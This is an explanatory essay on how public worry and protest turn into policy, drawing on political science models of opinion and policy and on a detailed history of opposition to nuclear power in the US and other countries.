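# Public and expert pressure as a brake on AI development

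## How public worry becomes policy

New technologies often alarm people, and this sometimes slows their development. In the second half of the twentieth century, nuclear power, recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) and genetically modified food all met public protest or warnings from scientists. Artificial intelligence has met both since about 2015. Some of this pressure led to binding rules or abandoned projects, and some changed very little. Political scientists have studied for decades how opinion becomes policy, mostly on budgets and social programs, and their models help show where a campaign succeeded or stalled.

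A brake is anything that makes a technology's research, construction or use slower than it would otherwise have been. A law against something that no company planned to do is therefore not a brake, but a bank's refusal to lend may be one, even if no official was involved. Research, construction and use can also be slowed separately. Scientists can postpone a class of experiments while existing products stay on sale. A licensing board can refuse a permit for a plant without restricting laboratories, and a supermarket chain can decline to stock a product that is still legal to make.

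### The steps from worry to effect

Pressure usually starts as widespread worry that people have not yet attached to a specific demand, organization or decision-maker. Before it slows anything, the issue normally has to gain salience, which is how much it matters to people compared with other issues. (A poll that asks only whether people are concerned about artificial intelligence measures their opinion but not the issue's salience.) Someone then has to turn the worry into a specific demand and take it to a body with the power to decide, such as a court, licensing board, town council, legislature or large buyer. That body has to make a rule it can enforce or impose a cost the developer cannot avoid, and the rule or cost has to affect the technology itself.

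Public worry can easily fail to become policy. In a hypothetical case, a company breeds a bacterium that digests waste plastic and plans a plant outside a small town. Seven in ten residents tell a pollster that they dislike the idea because the bacterium might escape and attack the water pipes. At the next election, the same people vote on rents and schools, and their worry about the plant leads to no new policy.

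Then a plastic water main bursts near the company's laboratory. Whatever the cause, the burst is a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that draws public and official attention to a problem, and the town talks about little else for several weeks. But some residents want a ban while others want inspections or compensation, so a politician who wants to help cannot tell what to vote for. A residents' group finally settles on a two-year moratorium, a temporary halt, and asks the town council for it. The council is the wrong venue because it has no authority over industrial permits.

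The state legislature does have the authority, but the bill has to pass a committee, and the chair declines to schedule a vote. A stage at which one actor can block the outcome is called a veto point. If the chair relents and the legislature passes a law that recommends safety guidelines, with no penalty for ignoring them, the company loses nothing. Even a moratorium with fines may only lead the company to build the same plant across the state line on the same schedule. But if the burst pipe had frightened the company's insurer, the higher premium might have ended the project without any law.

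The order is not fixed. A few scientists who run their own laboratories can act on their worries without first winning public attention, because they make the decisions themselves. Most campaigns by outsiders cannot skip this step.

### Why demand falls after a law passes

When a campaign does win a law, public demand for further action tends to fall, even if people are as worried as before. The standard account of this is the thermostatic model, which Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, set out for government spending. Let P* be the level of policy the public prefers and P the level it actually has. Demand for more policy is the difference:

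R = P* − P

The strictness of regulation can be scored from 0 to 100. If the public's preferred level, P*, is 70 and current policy is at 40, the demand for more regulation, R, is 30, and polls asking whether the government should do more will show strong support. A law that raises policy to 60 cuts R to 10. Demand falls by two thirds even though the public is no less worried, since P* is still 70. If a new accident then pushes P* up to 85, R climbs back to 25. If the legislature had instead raised policy to 80 while P* stayed at 70, R would be −10 and people would ask for less regulation.

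In the second half of the model, policy moves in the direction of R, the public's preference for more or less policy. Wlezien (1996), in *Dynamics of Representation*, treated policymakers' response to changes in preferences over time as a condition of democratic representation. The two halves form a loop like the one between a thermostat and a furnace. This is a problem for anyone who wants a strong brake, because each partial measure reduces the pressure that might have produced the next one. Survey answers about "more" or "less" also depend on what people believe current policy to be, so a law that looks stricter than it is could lower demand about as much as a strict one. Wlezien did not test this inference from the model.

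Wlezien tested the thermostat model on government spending. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll, Americans say whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount in different areas. Wlezien subtracted the "too much" share from the "too little" share to get net support for more spending, and followed it from 1977 to 1991. Nobody can directly observe P*, the level of spending the public prefers, so for defense he used Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a stand-in. Net support rose with that dislike and, as the model predicts, fell by about 2.7 points for each 1% increase in real defense appropriations.

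The response to social spending was far weaker, about 0.18 points for each 1%. People reacted to total social spending but, except for welfare, showed no reliable reaction to the budgets of individual programs. Wlezien attributed this to how little the public hears about individual programs, and he expected the thermostat to work only where policy is clear and salient. The study had only fifteen annual observations, and it measured responses to budgets, which have a dollar figure that a laboratory safety rule lacks. The public's response to rules on a new technology may well resemble its response to social programs more than its response to defense.

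The public seems to get much of its information about policy from news coverage. In the Niskanen Center's 2022 podcast interview *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?*, Stuart Soroka and Wlezien reported that television and newspapers give a good signal of where national policy is heading, and that the public as a whole adjusts in response, including people who follow politics little.

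### How attention fades

Demand can also fall when policy has hardly changed. The economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" that he thought most major domestic problems in the United States go through. The cycle starts with a pre-problem stage, in which a bad condition exists and has alarmed a few experts or interest groups but not the public. Conditions are often worse at this stage than after the public notices.

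The next stage is alarmed discovery, often after a dramatic series of events. Downs observed that people in this stage are also euphoric, because they believe society can solve the problem soon and without changing much. They then gradually realize that a real solution would cost a great deal of money and take something away from people who benefit from the present arrangement, often millions of them. His example was smog, which comes from the same cars that give their owners mobility. Interest then declines almost imperceptibly, as some people get discouraged, some avoid the subject because it feels threatening, and some get bored. By then, another issue is usually gaining attention.

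Downs called the last stage the post-problem stage, a long period of reduced public attention with occasional revivals. It differs from the first stage because the agencies and programs that governments set up during the surge in attention usually outlast it. The Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created for the War on Poverty, was still running programs when poverty was no longer front-page news.

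Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle. The likely ones hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and do not stay exciting. A feared technology can fit this description rather well, because before any disaster it may have hurt no one, while it already has customers and investors.

Downs described the cycle but did not measure it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looks for it in the structure of the US federal government. The paper covers 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organization, sorted by policy area and decade. Nearly every area had a clear peak. Energy had 54% of its events in the 1970s (extended to mid-1982), and defense had 61% in the 1940s. The peaks came during the period of greatest public concern or in the one just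 after it.

Activity then fell, but in areas that peaked early enough to allow a comparison, it averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before. Counting organizations is a crude way to measure policy, as Peters and Hogwood acknowledged, since governments can move offices around without changing what they do. Still, the pattern supports the more hopeful part of Downs's account, that what officials build during a short period of public attention can remain after it fades.

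The thermostat and the attention cycle are hard to tell apart because public demand rises and then falls in both. A repeal would show which one was at work. Weakening the law should bring the demand back if people had gone quiet because they were satisfied, but if they were bored or discouraged, a repeal might pass almost unnoticed until the next focusing event.

The political scientist John Kingdon addressed timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on interviews with people who worked in and around US health and transportation policy. He described three streams that run largely independently. In the problem stream, statistics, a crisis or complaints lead officials to see a condition as a problem. In the policy stream, specialists draft and refine proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power has asked for them. The political stream consists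 of elections, changes of administration, the national mood and pressure from organized groups. A major change becomes likely when the three streams meet, during a brief opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window.

In the town with the burst water main, a ready-made permit law from a neighboring state could have gone to a vote while the pipe was still in the news. A group that starts drafting on the day of the accident will probably finish after the window has closed. Kingdon's scheme is easier to apply after a law has passed, because windows are much easier to recognize in hindsight. But it explains why specialists write detailed proposals that have no chance of passing this year.

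### Whether opinion moves policy at all

All of this assumes that officials pay some attention to what the public wants. The best-known challenge to that assumption is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014), which examined 1,779 cases between 1981 and 2002 in which a national survey asked Americans whether they favored a specific change in federal policy. For each case, Gilens and Page estimated support at the median income, to represent the average citizen, and at the 90th percentile, as a proxy for economic elites. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

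"Testing Theories of American Politics" measured whether organized interests favored or opposed a policy by recording the positions of the groups on *Fortune* magazine's lists of powerful lobbies and of ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. Its index was ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups against + 1), with groups that held weak positions counting half. Because of the logarithms, an eleventh group on one side changes the index less than a second one does.

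The table gives the estimated effect of each on adoption, with every measure scaled from 0 to 1.

| | Taken alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

The opinion of average citizens predicts US policy well on its own, but its effect nearly disappears once the model includes the opinions of affluent citizens and the positions of interest groups. With those two held neutral, a proposal had roughly a 30% chance of adoption whether few average citizens wanted it or most did. The chance rose from 18% when one in five affluent citizens supported a proposal to 45% when four in five did. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on US policy. They often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

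A simpler count in the same article found that when 80% of the public favored a change, it happened about 43% of the time, and when a narrow majority did, about 30% of the time. These rates matter just as much for anyone hoping to slow a technology by law. Gilens and Page attributed the low rates to the veto points of the American system, which divides power between the states and Washington, among the branches of government and between two chambers of Congress. Interest groups also make change less likely. Among the 1,357 proposals on which at least one group took a side, most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of cases and favored it in 36%.

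The same bias can also help opponents slow a technology. If a project needs permission to start, as a nuclear reactor does, they may need to win at only one veto point, whereas a new law has to get through all of them.

*When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reexamined the same 1,779 cases. Majorities of the middle-income and affluent groups agreed in 89.6% of them, which left 185 disagreements. The affluent got their way in 98 of those (53%) and the middle in 87 (47%), a gap that chance could easily produce. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favored and 26% of those that only the middle favored, so the affluent had a modest advantage in getting new policy through. But these counts don't measure influence, since a group can win because somebody more powerful happened to agree with it.

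Peter Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, centered his reply on this kind of coincidence. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, he wrote that he and Gilens agree both income groups "fairly often get the policies they favor". They disagree about how often, and Gilens held that the coincidence was too rare to satisfy middle-income Americans.

Gilens's earlier work had looked only at proposals on which support among the rich and the poor differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026) later showed, in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, that this choice produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each of two groups disappears when the groups are combined. Among the proposals the affluent liked better, and also among those the poor liked better, more support among the poor went with a higher chance of adoption. But the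 proposals the affluent preferred were adopted more often overall, and support among the poor was generally lower for them. When the groups are combined, adoption therefore no longer rises with support among the poor, and it rises more steeply with support among the affluent.

To check, Enns generated 1,000 artificial datasets in which the two groups had exactly equal influence and ran Gilens's procedure on them. The procedure returned an effect of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, close to the 0.02 and 0.46 that Gilens found in the real data. With a correction for the paradox, the estimates from the real data became 0.33 and 0.31.

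Enns was careful to explain why this does not prove equal influence. When he built artificial data in which only the affluent counted, a corrected analysis still gave the middle and the affluent about the same effect. Their opinions are too alike (the raw correlation is 0.94) for this method to separate them. The 2014 article did not rely on the ten-point rule, so the paradox does not directly refute it. Enns objects instead that its result depends heavily on how much of the similarity between income groups one attributes to measurement error, and nobody knows the true amount. He preferred to treat the public as a whole. When he did, public opinion strongly predicted policy change even with interest groups in the model, and its estimated effect (3.11) was not statistically distinguishable from that of business groups (2.37).

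In the blog post *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated ..."?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether this changes the political picture, given that rich people seem to have more say. Enns agreed that influence probably differs a great deal between the 90th percentile and the very top, but said these surveys don't cover the very top. The "affluent" in the data had household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two schoolteachers might earn together.

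The claim that average citizens have no influence no longer has good support, and neither does the claim that they have equal influence. Organized groups have influence in both Gilens and Page's analysis and Enns's. The 43% figure also stands, because it is a count that statistical corrections don't change. All 1,779 cases were federal proposals definite enough for a yes-or-no survey question, so the data don't cover public worry that had not yet become a proposal. They also exclude decisions by town councils, state legislatures, insurers and investors.

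## How protest and accidents affected nuclear power

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. Actual capacity that year was about 100 gigawatts. Over those decades, a protest movement formed around dozens of proposed plants, a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and utilities stopped ordering new reactors. Interest rates also soared, and growth in electricity demand fell by more than half. The timing alone is therefore weak evidence that public fear stopped nuclear power, though supporters and opponents have both concluded that it did.

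### Why reactors frightened people

Radiation from the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, probably killed nobody. The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, killed about 30 people within months, and a group of United Nations agencies later projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the most exposed people. Air pollution from coal kills far more people than that every year, but coal plants never caused as much fear.

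In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described how four groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, above smoking, handguns and cars. Members of a business and community club put it eighth, and a group of risk experts put it 20th. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power had one of the lowest death tolls on the list in an average year. They feared an exceptional year, in which many of them expected 10,000 deaths or more.

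Slovic and colleagues also had people rate hazards on qualities other than deaths, and most of the ratings fell into two clusters. Slovic's "dread risk" cluster covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and endanger some people while benefiting others. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that are new, invisible, poorly understood by science or slow to show their harm. Handguns scored high only on dread, microwave ovens (then new) only on unknown risk, and reactor accidents on both. Dread mattered more for policy, because people wanted stricter government regulation of the hazards they dreaded more.

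These ratings date from the late 1970s, when the protest movement was already large. They are consistent with dread causing the opposition, but people may also have come to dread reactors after years of hearing from opponents.

Fear of a technology has to spread before it has political effects. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes two stages in this process. Information about an event first passes through "stations" such as scientists, news media, activist groups, public agencies and circles of friends. Each selects some of the information, interprets it and passes on a changed version. People and institutions then respond, and their responses have further consequences, such as new regulation, higher insurance premiums, lost sales or distrust of similar technologies. The paper's main example is Three Mile Island. The accident injured hardly anyone,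 but it devastated the utility that owned the plant and led to stricter rules for the whole nuclear industry and greater public opposition to it.

The stations can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt, which kill many people but worried the public rather little. They offered the scheme as a framework, not yet a theory, and one weakness is that almost any reaction can be classed as amplifying or weakening a signal after the fact. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, supports the general idea. It concluded that these social processes substantially shape the economic and social damage an event does.

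### From a friendly agency to the courts

Until the late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made nearly all the decisions about civilian nuclear power in the United States, and both wanted the industry to grow. Anyone who complained to the AEC about a reactor was asking the industry's main promoter to restrict that reactor.

In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the political scientists Baumgartner and Jones (1991) contrasted the Americans of 1955, who expected atomic electricity to be "too cheap to meter," with those of two decades later, who were just as sure that it was dangerous and "somehow devious." In an article of the same year, *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, they explained how this change of image changed policy. As press coverage grew more negative, officials outside the small group that made nuclear policy saw a reason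 to get involved. Each new committee, court or state agency then gave critics another platform, which made the coverage worse. Opponents learned to seek out the venues most favorable to them. Baumgartner and Jones called the result "subsystem collapse." Hudson, in *Subsystem collapse*, quotes their definition of it as a reorganization that lets interests unfriendly to an industry "intrude in the policy process in critical ways."

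A dispute over a plant on Chesapeake Bay shows how a decision in one venue could change the rules for all the others. The National Environmental Policy Act took effect in January 1970 and required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) wrote rules that limited this duty. Its licensing boards, which held hearings on each plant, could ignore matters such as the heated water a reactor releases unless someone raised them. If another agency had certified that a plant met its pollution standards, the AEC would not review the issue itself.

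Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland challenged the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC) environmental review rules in the federal appeals court in Washington. In July 1971 the court held that the AEC's reading of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act." It ruled that the agency had to weigh environmental costs itself at every important stage, even if no one had objected. The AEC chose not to appeal and rewrote its rules. It also reopened the environmental reviews of plants already in progress, and licensing slowed sharply for more than a year.

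The opponents of Calvert Cliffs increased the burden on every later applicant, although they did not stop the plant itself, and both of its reactors were running by 1977. According to a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, each permit to build and each license to operate had to be based on weighing environmental, economic and technical benefits and costs. Because a reactor needed both, objectors had two chances to bring their case to a hearing. Congress, meanwhile, had broken up the AEC, and in 1977 it also abolished the Joint Committee.

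States could also restrict nuclear power. Federal law preempted state rules on radiation safety, meaning that states could not set their own, but states still regulated electricity prices and decided what kinds of plant their utilities needed. In 1976 California voters rejected a ballot measure against nuclear power by about two to one. The state legislature had just passed a milder law, which blocked new plants until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste permanently. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because California had justified it on economic grounds, as protection against the cost of plants that might have to close when their waste storage filled up. No permanent disposal site has opened, and the law has acted as a moratorium on new plants ever since.

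### How delay led to cancellation

Opponents rarely needed a ban, because they could delay a plant by joining its licensing case as "interveners," questioning the utility's experts and appealing. Regulators were also learning as they went. When an accident or a new analysis exposed a weakness, as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote new rules and applied many of them to plants that were already partly built.

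The industry had made itself vulnerable to such changes. Koomey pointed out in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities began building many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete. Crews then had to tear out and redo finished work. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) used a 1988 federal cost database that lists a growing number of safety rules, constant redesign, rework, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low worker morale among the reasons costs rose.

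Time was expensive because utilities had borrowed most of the money, and they often could not charge customers for a plant until it ran. Suppose a company spends an amount K evenly over T years and pays interest at a rate r, which compounds. By the end it owes

K × (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT)

K is the "overnight cost," what the plant would cost if the company could build it in a single night and pay no interest. For a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion, the formula gives these totals:

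| Construction time | 10% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $1.37 billion | $1.62 billion |
| 12 years | $1.93 billion | $2.81 billion |

At 15%, going from six years to twelve nearly triples the interest, from $0.62 billion to $1.81 billion, even if the extra years bring no extra work. The timing of a delay also matters. A three-year wait before construction starts costs the company little, because it has borrowed little by then. The same wait at the end, when hearings on the operating license took place, raises the $1.37 billion to $1.85 billion, because the whole plant has been paid for and sits idle.

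At each stage, a utility could compare the remaining cost of a reactor with the value of the electricity it expected to sell. If the remaining cost was too high, it made sense to quit, even after enormous spending. The cover of a 1984 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment shows a reactor in Washington State that its owners had shelved when it was 60% complete, after spending $2.1 billion on it. The report concludes that no electric utility would seriously consider ordering a new reactor.

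### The Shoreham plant

In 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company announced a reactor at Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York. It expected to spend about $75 million and open the plant in 1973. A residents' organization, the Lloyd Harbor Study Group, contested the construction permit in long hearings, and the company did not receive the permit until 1973. By then it had also enlarged the design from about 540 to 820 megawatts. In June 1979, just over two months after the Three Mile Island accident, some 15,000 people demonstrated at the site, and police arrested about 600 of them.

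The demonstration did not stop the work, but a change in federal rules gave opponents a better opportunity. In 1980 the NRC began to require a workable emergency plan for the area within about ten miles of each reactor, and it assumed that state and local officials would help carry it out. Long Island is narrow and crowded, and people east of the plant would have had to drive toward it to leave the island. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where Shoreham stands, voted 15 to 1 that no evacuation could work and that the county would take no part in planning one. Governor Mario Cuomo sided with the county.

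Suffolk County had no authority over reactor safety, but the federal process needed the county's police and its signature on an emergency plan. By withholding both, the county gained a veto that the law had not formally given it. The company wrote a plan that used its own employees to direct traffic, but a state court ruled that they had no legal power to do so. The NRC eventually changed its rules to allow a utility's plan, and in April 1989 it granted Shoreham a full-power license.

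By then the company was willing to give up the plant. It had run the reactor only for low-power tests, the plant had cost nearly $6 billion, and the company needed the state's permission to raise its rates. Under an agreement with Cuomo, it recovered most of the cost from its customers and sold the plant for one dollar to a state authority, which dismantled the reactor.

Protesters were responsible for only part of Shoreham's $6 billion cost. State regulators found that the company's mismanagement accounted for about $1.4 billion. The plant's emergency diesel generators also failed in tests when a crankshaft broke. If Shoreham had been finished on its original schedule, it would have opened years before the rule that led to its closure.

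### How much of the decline was due to pressure

Utilities order plants for the demand they expect when the plants open. From about 1960 to the early 1970s, electricity use grew by around 7% a year. After the oil shocks it grew by around 3%, according to Koomey. A utility that planned for ten years of 7% growth expected to sell 97% more electricity by the end of the decade, but at 3% it sold only 34% more. The industry usually aims for 15% to 20% more capacity than peak demand. In 1975 it had 35% more, and the surplus stayed at 30% or above through 1984. Interest rates peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981.

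Officials at the time gave a similar account. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, lists five main reasons for cancellations and delays, in this order: slower demand growth, trouble with financing, slow regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and construction problems. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983) also attributes cancellations to demand, finance and regulation.

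The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island came too late to explain much of the decline of nuclear power in the US. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculated that 40% of US reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 happened before it. The last order dates from 1978, and utilities later canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. This is good evidence that the accident did not start the decline, but weaker evidence that protest didn't, because opponents had been using courts and hearings for most of a decade by then and could have contributed to the early cancellations.

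Coal plants faced the same slump in demand and the same interest rates as nuclear plants, but utilities canceled more than 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, over twice as many as coal units. Part of the reason was that reactors take longer to build and need more capital, so high interest rates hurt them more. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) also points to politics. In states whose politics were more favorable to environmental causes, nuclear plants cost more to build, but coal plants did not. Many environmentalists in the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, so this pattern is consistent with local opposition raising costs. The study treats the evidence as suggestive, and such states may also differ in wages or in how they regulate utilities.

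Researchers have argued most about costs. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and they fell in some places and periods, so the researchers concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. If so, the American increase must come largely from American conditions. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, used their figures to show that US costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for later plants. Construction times rose from 40–60 months to a routine 150–200. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by one of the three researchers, dates the break in the cost trend to the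 Three Mile Island accident, when about a third of the eventual US fleet was under construction.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, rejected the original paper's data and conclusion. They wrote that only South Korea showed falling costs in the period of large modern reactors, and that its figures came from the country's own nuclear utility without an independent audit. They calculated that the dataset included €73 billion of France's €106 billion total, leaving out €10 billion of engineering, labor and pre-operating costs and €23 billion of interest. Their main complaint was that overnight costs exclude interest, which is important for projects that take a decade. They agreed that Three Mile Island raised costs through new rules and longer construction, but thought other problems mattered more.

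Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimated and final costs. But the critics were right about interest, which supports the case that pressure mattered. Delay raises costs mainly through interest, which overnight costs exclude, so a study of overnight costs will miss much of the expense that hearings and lawsuits added.

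Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs for 107 US plants rose by 115% each time total capacity doubled (a learning rate of −115%). Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that utilities built most. For one of these, a Westinghouse reactor, they divided the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 into 61 accounts. Indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings made up 72% of the increase. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour dropped abruptly between 1979 and 1980, just after Three Mile Island, and over the full period it declined five to six times faster than in construction generally.

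For the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, they estimated that about 30% of the increase between 1976 and 2017 came from inspectors and other safety staff interfering with the work. Research and redesign accounted for another 30% or so, and worsening site management and morale for much of the rest.

The 30% covers only the direct costs of one building, which made up 3% to 4% of a plant's cost, though people sometimes quote it as the share of all nuclear costs due to regulation. Most of the increase in that building's cost also came after 1987, when Westinghouse switched to a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The 30% may also understate the effect of regulation, because redesign and low morale were partly reactions to the rules. Regulators would have tightened some rules even without protest, because reactors had caught fire and melted down.

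Falling demand is the best explanation of why utilities stopped ordering reactors in the 1970s. Pressure had more effect on reactors already under construction, making them slower and more expensive to build, and it later helped discourage utilities from ordering more. In 1989 GAO named higher costs and strong public opposition as the reasons not to expect new orders.

### Why protest worked in some countries and not in others

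The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, West Germany and the United States in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986). All four had large antinuclear movements and faced the same oil shocks, but their governments reacted very differently. Kitschelt attributed the difference to two features of each political system. The first is how easily outsiders can enter it, through parties, an independent legislature, or consultation with interest groups. The second is how well the state can carry out its policies, which depends on centralization, the courts, and control over finance and industry.

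| | Access for outsiders | State's ability to carry out policy | What protesters mainly did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Lobbying, elections, referendum | The government revised its plans |
| United States | Open | Weak | Hearings, lawsuits, lobbying | Delay and stalemate |
| France | Closed | Strong | Demonstrations, occupations | The program went ahead |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Occupations, demonstrations, lawsuits | Delay and stalemate |

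French protesters were at least as determined as American ones. At Creys-Malville in 1977, tens of thousands marched on the site of a planned reactor, police grenades killed one man, and construction continued. The French state owned the utility, backed its loans and gave local opponents few ways to block a permit. In West Germany, thousands occupied the site of a proposed plant at Wyhl in 1975, an administrative court halted the work, and the plant was never built. The closed party system also led German opponents to help found their own party, the Greens, an effect Kitschelt thought typical.

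The theory fits these four countries well, but each is the only example of its type. France also had little coal or oil of its own, which gave it more reason to persist with nuclear power, and four cases are too few to separate the effect of this from the effect of its government's structure.

In November 1978, Austrians voted against switching on a finished nuclear reactor at Zwentendorf, on the Danube. The no side won 50.5% of the vote, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had expected the referendum to give him political cover for starting the plant. He had hinted that he might resign if he lost, so some opponents of his government may have voted no to remove him. He stayed in office, and parliament banned nuclear power within weeks. The plant has never run. The vote came four months before the Three Mile Island accident and more than seven years before Chernobyl, which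 shows that a country could ban nuclear power without a disaster prompting it.

For the effect of a disaster on many countries at once, the most ambitious evidence is from Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*. They followed all 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power plant and measured the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors. Their basic equation is

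y = β × PostChernobyl + ΓX + γ + ε

Here y is that change in a given country and year, and PostChernobyl is 1 after the accident and 0 before it. X stands for other influences such as income per person, γ for permanent differences between countries, and ε for everything else. The number of interest, β, is the difference in yearly growth between the two periods.

Among the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, β was −0.70 with no further controls, −1.19 when controlling for income, and −1.01 with a separate trend for each country. These democracies had each been adding about one reactor per year, so a drop of this size means growth nearly stopped. For the other 19 countries, the corresponding estimates were 0.01, −0.28 and −0.30.

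Makarin and colleagues think that fossil-fuel interests helped turn fear into policy. In the US Congress, donations from fossil-fuel companies had no clear link with votes against nuclear power before Chernobyl. Afterward, the same member tended to vote against it more when receiving more of this money, and the link was strongest on close votes. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power. They did not speak more about other safety issues, which suggests that coal was the reason. An earlier version of the study, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), found a larger nuclear slowdown in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves. Opponents of nuclear power thus had commercial allies who gained from any restriction, and protest movements against other technologies may lack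 such allies.

The estimates for democracies are too large to credit to Chernobyl alone. A reactor that opened in 1987 had usually been on order since the early 1970s, so the number of openings reflects decisions made long before the accident. In the United States, every order after 1973 ended in cancellation, so openings would have dwindled at about this time even without Chernobyl. US growth also continued after 1986. Makarin and colleagues count 90 American reactors in 1985, and GAO reported that the NRC had licensed 110 by the end of 1988. Analyzing new orders, or cancellations by date, would better test the accident's effect. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* also treats the accident as one factor among several, and GZERO Media (2026) notes that world nuclear capacity kept growing after it, though more slowly.

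Chernobyl changed policy in some countries. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and the country had closed its reactors by 1990. Elsewhere, opponents mostly blocked new plants and left old ones running. This was a perverse result for a movement that began with worries about safety. Makarin and colleagues found that reactors built before 1986 often ran past their planned retirement dates and that such plants were more likely to have accidents.

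### Nuclear power's return

Opposition to nuclear power went furthest in Germany. A government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed on a phase-out in 2000, but Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011 led Merkel to reverse course within days, and Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Fukushima affected opinion elsewhere too. In Gallup's polls, 62% of Americans favored nuclear energy in 2010 and 44% did in 2016.

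By 2025 support for nuclear power in the United States was back to 61%, and several governments were reversing earlier decisions. In May of that year Belgium's parliament repealed a 2003 phase-out law, and Sweden's parliament approved state support for new reactors, although the country had voted in 1980 to phase out nuclear power. But Taiwan shut its last reactor the same month. Concern about climate change had been shifting opinion for years, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine made dependence on imported gas look dangerous. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, reported that the Iran war was adding to the shift toward nuclear power.

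US President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power in May 2025. One required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the administration set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

Demand has also returned, partly because of data centers for artificial intelligence. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype*, technology companies obtain nuclear power mainly by signing long-term, fixed-price contracts for electricity from existing or planned plants, or by forming partnerships with young companies that are developing smaller reactors. The best-known contract is for Three Mile Island's undamaged Unit 1, which went back into service in 1985 and closed in September 2019, although, as Physics Today reported, its license ran until 2034. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the unit's output for 20 years, and the owner began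 work to restart it.

Such a contract removes the uncertainty about demand that ruined many projects in the 1970s, but it does much less to limit construction costs. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, met no protest on the scale of Shoreham's, yet they opened years late, in 2023 and 2024, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. Private lenders remain cautious, and Weibezahn, Steigerwald and Aghahosseini (2026) describe a shift toward financing that puts more of the construction risk on taxpayers or electricity customers. For now, restarting a closed reactor is a far safer investment than building a new one.

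The new support could also fade. A few weeks after the executive orders, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. Lovering, a nuclear energy advocate who led the 2016 cost study, warned in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that political control of the regulator could turn the public against nuclear energy again.

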